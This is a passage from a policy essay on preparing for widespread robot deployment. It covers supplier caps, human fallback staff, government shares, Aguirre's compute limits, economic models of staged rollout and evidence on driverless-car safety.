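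It's best to start these measures before increasing returns put one company far ahead. Public hospitals could act now without a new law by refusing to buy more than 40% of their robots from any one developer.

### People who can still do the work

If every supplier's robots have to stop, only people can replace them. Private companies probably keep too few people for this. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) models the choice as maximising

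*B*(*a*) + *β* · *H*(*z*(*a*)),

where *a* is the amount of AI help, *B* is its immediate benefit, and *H* is the future value of the human ability *z* that remains. When AI help replaces practice, *z* falls as *a* rises. Users give this future value a smaller weight *β* than society would, so they choose more AI than is best for society. The paper assumes the difference in weights rather than measuring it, and it concerns reasoning, not lifting patients. But the assumption is plausible for a hospital, because the whole city benefits from trained staff in an emergency while the hospital pays their wages.

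Suppose the hospitals reserve 300 of the robots' 3,000 daily shifts for people, at an extra cost of $200 a shift. This would cost $60,000 a day, or $15 a day for each of their 4,000 beds. If the robots had to stop, the hospitals would lose 2,700 daily shifts instead of 3,000, and would still be 1,800 short after the first week's replacements instead of 2,100. At the earlier rate of 300 newly trained shifts a week, they would need six more weeks to recover instead of seven. That saves only one week, but if the experienced workers could double the rate of training, recovery would take three more weeks instead of six.

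The staff also need practice. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France airliner over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched off. The pilots held the nose too high until the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people on board died. In 2013 the American aviation regulator urged airlines to have their pilots fly by hand more often. Nuclear power stations regularly send their control-room staff to simulators to practise emergencies. A hospital could run one ward without robots for a day each month.

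People also need machines and buildings they can use without AI. If a city banned a robotaxi's software, it could put drivers in cars that still had steering wheels, but not in a Zoox, which has none. NHTSA told Reason it plans to stop requiring features such as manual brake pedals in driverless cars. In October, the agency also proposed no longer requiring manual turn signals in cars without manual driving controls, according to Land Line's *DOT clearing path for driverless vehicles*. These changes are sensible for a car nobody drives, but a city that wants a fallback may have to require some of its taxis to keep their manual controls.

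A minimum staffing requirement is the hardest measure to introduce late. A legislature can vote in a day to require 300 trained people per shift, but if the last experienced workers retired ten years earlier, training new ones might take years.

### Public shares and vetoes

A government can own part of a developer and vote on its decisions, but even a majority stake restrains the developer only if the government uses its votes. Britain rescued the Royal Bank of Scotland in 2008 and ended up with more than 80% of it, but left the managers to run it. A regulator later found that a unit of the bank had mistreated many struggling small businesses during those years.

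A "golden share" is much cheaper, and gives a government a veto over certain decisions but no claim on the profits. Since 1987, Britain has held one in Rolls-Royce, which makes reactors for nuclear submarines, and can use it to block a sale of the nuclear business. A similar share in a robot developer could let a government block the removal of a regulator's stop key or the transfer of the update keys to another country.

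Ordinary shares get more expensive as a company grows. A tenth of a developer worth $10 billion costs $1 billion, while a tenth of one worth $1 trillion costs $100 billion. Neither stake is enough on its own to win a shareholder vote. Owning shares would make the government reluctant to stop the robots, much as relying on taxes from AI companies would. A controlling stake might also help a ruler who wanted to misuse the robots.

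Governments can delay public ownership longer than the other measures. They have bought or seized large companies during crises, sometimes within days, although late purchases can be very expensive.

### Aguirre's plan for the most capable systems

A different approach is to limit the AI itself before companies put it into machines. The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues that governments should prevent the development of AI that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once. He would still allow "Tool AI", which lacks at least one of those properties or stays under guaranteed human control. His plan has four parts:

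1. Developers would report the computing used by any model above 10²⁵ FLOP in total or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. A FLOP is one step of arithmetic.
2. No AI system could use more than 10²⁷ FLOP in total, including training, or run faster than 10²⁰ FLOP per second. No existing system had passed the first limit when he wrote.
3. Companies that built systems with all three properties would be liable for harm even if they had been careful, and courts could order dangerous work to stop. Executives could be personally liable. Companies could escape this strict liability by showing that a system was limited or controllable.
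4. Developers would need licences, with stricter conditions for more capable systems. For the most capable, they would have to guarantee safety before starting development.

Aguirre would enforce the limits partly through the chips. A chip could run only a certain amount of computing before its licence expired, and several authorities might have to sign the renewal. Few companies make advanced AI chips, so he thinks governments could check compliance without watching ordinary computer users. These controls would work better in data centres than on robots, which may carry their own chips and need to work offline.

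He concedes that the plan would raise privacy and surveillance concerns, that the limits would apply to ever smaller groups of chips as chips get faster, and that better algorithms would let developers do more within the same limit. He cites a study of image recognition in which the computing needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same rate applied to the most capable AI, a developer could do with 10²⁵ FLOP after five years what had once taken 10²⁷, since 2.5⁵ is about 98. Governments would have to lower the limit from 10²⁷ to his original reporting threshold to keep capabilities from rising.

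The plan also needs America and China each to decide that they don't want superintelligence. Aguirre admits that nobody has had much success stopping major powers from developing technologies they badly wanted. Whoever issues the permissions would also have great power over every company that needs them.

Aguirre's plan mostly limits what AI can do rather than how much society depends on it, which is a bigger gap for widely deployed robots. He would leave driverless cars under their existing rules because they are autonomous but narrow. A million cleaning robots might also escape the strictest rules, even though a city's hospitals could become unable to do without them. His limits would reduce the danger of an AI that nobody could control, but a country would still need other measures to keep ordinary robots replaceable.

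Aguirre acknowledges that the limits he proposes would delay some medical advances, which he calls "a real cost". He argues that people can wait for the benefits and still get most of them, but may not be able to undo a catastrophe.

### When a slow rollout is worth its cost

That answer depends on how likely the catastrophe is and how much the delay costs. Suppose a country can deploy robots everywhere now, or deploy a few, watch for serious harm, and expand in a second period if none appears. In arbitrary units, full rollout gains 100 and staged rollout gains only 40, because most of the benefits arrive later. A serious harm costs 2,000 if the country can't undo the deployment and 50 if it can. With a 10% chance of harm:

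- Full rollout is worth 100 − 0.1 × 2,000 = −100.
- Staged rollout is worth 40 − 0.1 × 50 = 35.

If the chance of harm is *p*, the two are equal when 100 − 2,000*p* = 40 − 50*p*, so *p* is about 3%. At a 1% chance, full rollout is worth 80 and staging only 39.5. The other numbers matter too:

| Assumption | Full rollout at 10% | Staging at 10% | Staging is better if the chance of harm exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
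| Original example | −100 | 35 | 3% |
| Staging gains only 10 | −100 | 5 | 5% |
| Harm after full rollout costs 400 | 60 | 35 | 17% |
| The small fleet reveals the harm only one time in five | −100 | −121 | 15% |
| The country can undo a full rollout just as cheaply | 95 | 35 | Never |

A staged rollout is worse than a full one if the harm is unlikely or fairly mild, or if the country could undo a full rollout. It is also worse if the first stage is too small to reveal the problem, because the country gives up early benefits and then suffers the same disaster when it expands. In that row, both choices are worse than not deploying at all, which is worth zero.

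Economists disagree about how a country finds out whether a technology is harmful. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that it learns simply as time passes. In their model, some industries can't switch back after a disaster, so adoption should start slowly and speed up as years pass without one. Once enough time has passed, a faster-improving technology should spread more slowly than a slower-improving one, because they assume that more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and because a short delay matters less when the future benefits are so large.

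Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that a country learns about AI's harms by using it. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, has a 25% chance of causing damage of 4 in each, and the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. If the country can reverse adoption, it should adopt fully at once, because it breaks even on average in the first period and learns whether to continue. If adoption is irreversible, the best choice in Gans's model is to start at half of full adoption. The ability to withdraw robots is therefore a reason to deploy them faster, and measures that preserve this ability could appeal to people who dislike delay.

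Some effects of robots become clear through wider use, and others only with time. Discovering a rare fault in the robots' grip may require thousands of working robots, while learning whether nurses forget how to lift patients may take years, however many robots there are. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models both kinds of learning together. It finds that a cap on growth that changes with new evidence gives the best guarantee against the worst case, even if the company knows more than the regulator. Among rules with that guarantee, it is also the only one a regulator would never later have reason to replace. But the model assumes that the regulator can enforce the cap perfectly, which is optimistic if the developer has allies in the legislature.

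*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes a similar two-stage rule based on a different argument. It argues that a tax on expected harm falls short because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't see what each one expects. The regulator would instead choose between immediate release and a controlled trial, then use the trial's results to decide whether to release or withdraw the system.

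### The costs of early limits

Early rules can be wrong because rule-makers can't foresee how a technology will develop. These mistakes can last a long time, as with federal car standards that assume a human driver. Collingridge's preference for correctable decisions applies to regulations as well as to machines, and a rule that expires is easier to correct because the regulator has to reconsider it anyway.

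Early limits can also protect the companies that meet them first. *Reason* points out that Zoox was the first and only company with a commercial exemption for a driverless car, and that NHTSA planned for oversight to evolve "as Zoox's technology advances". If the agency writes general standards around one company's car, other companies may have to copy that car. Fixed costs are also harder for small companies to bear. A $20 million safety case adds $8,000 per car in a fleet of 2,500, but $80,000 per car in a fleet of 250. A regulator could reduce the early companies' advantage by publishing the tests and sharing the cost of a newcomer's first safety case, but probably couldn't remove it.

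The most serious objection is that delay could lead to more deaths. Waymo reports that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. A study with the insurer Swiss Re of 25.3 million miles of Waymo driving found 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. Insurance claims are a useful check because Waymo doesn't decide what counts as one. However, the study isn't fully independent, because Waymo employees helped write it.

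Neither figure shows how many deaths driverless cars prevent, because fatal crashes are rare. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was at least as safe as human drivers. That would take 2,500 cars 2.2 years if each drove 50,000 miles a year, and it would take 250 cars 22 years. A very tight cap on the number of cars would therefore stop a regulator from getting the evidence it needs before raising the cap.

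A cap on driverless cars directly causes few additional deaths at first, but many more later if it delays their widespread use. Human drivers would cause about 1.6 deaths over the 125 million miles that 2,500 driverless cars drive in a year, so allowing another 2,500 would save at most about 1.6 lives a year. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year. If driverless cars did a tenth of the driving and killed half as many people per mile as human drivers, they would save about 2,000 lives a year. An early cap that delayed that point by two years would therefore lead to about 4,000 more deaths.

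That is a strong reason to let a cap rise quickly once the evidence is good. RAND's later report *The Enemy of Good* (2017) found that introducing cars only slightly safer than human drivers would usually save more lives over the following decades than waiting for nearly perfect ones. Its comparison doesn't include the possibility that a country becomes unable to withdraw the cars. The case against waiting is weaker for most humanoids, because getting a laundry-folding robot a year later means more time spent on chores but rarely leads to a death.

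### What has to come first

Measures that need only a vote can wait, but those that need trained people, working competitors or particular parts inside each machine have to be prepared early, because a government can't produce these quickly in an emergency.

The first measures should be a reliable way to stop the robots and a cap on fleet size that rises as the developer demonstrates that it can stop them reliably. Software updates can add some stop commands later, but they can't add a button or a second circuit to a million robots already in people's homes. The cap also allows more time to put the other measures in place.

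Practised staff and alternative suppliers also have to be in place before hospitals depend on the robots. Their numbers can be small at first but have to grow with the fleet. Registration should begin with the first sale, since it costs little then and the early machines are the hardest to find later. The first permits should expire while refusing to renew them would still cause little trouble.

A legislature could introduce stricter liability and public shares even after robots were widespread, because both measures act on the company rather than on the work its robots do. Incident reporting could also start late, but there is little reason to wait, since each year of delay would leave the regulator with less of the evidence it needs to set the cap.

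A government could still wait too long to adopt the less urgent measures, since companies and their customers may resist them more strongly once they have robots to lose. That resistance is weak now because so few humanoids do practical work that a cap of 10,000 working robots per developer would hardly restrict anyone.
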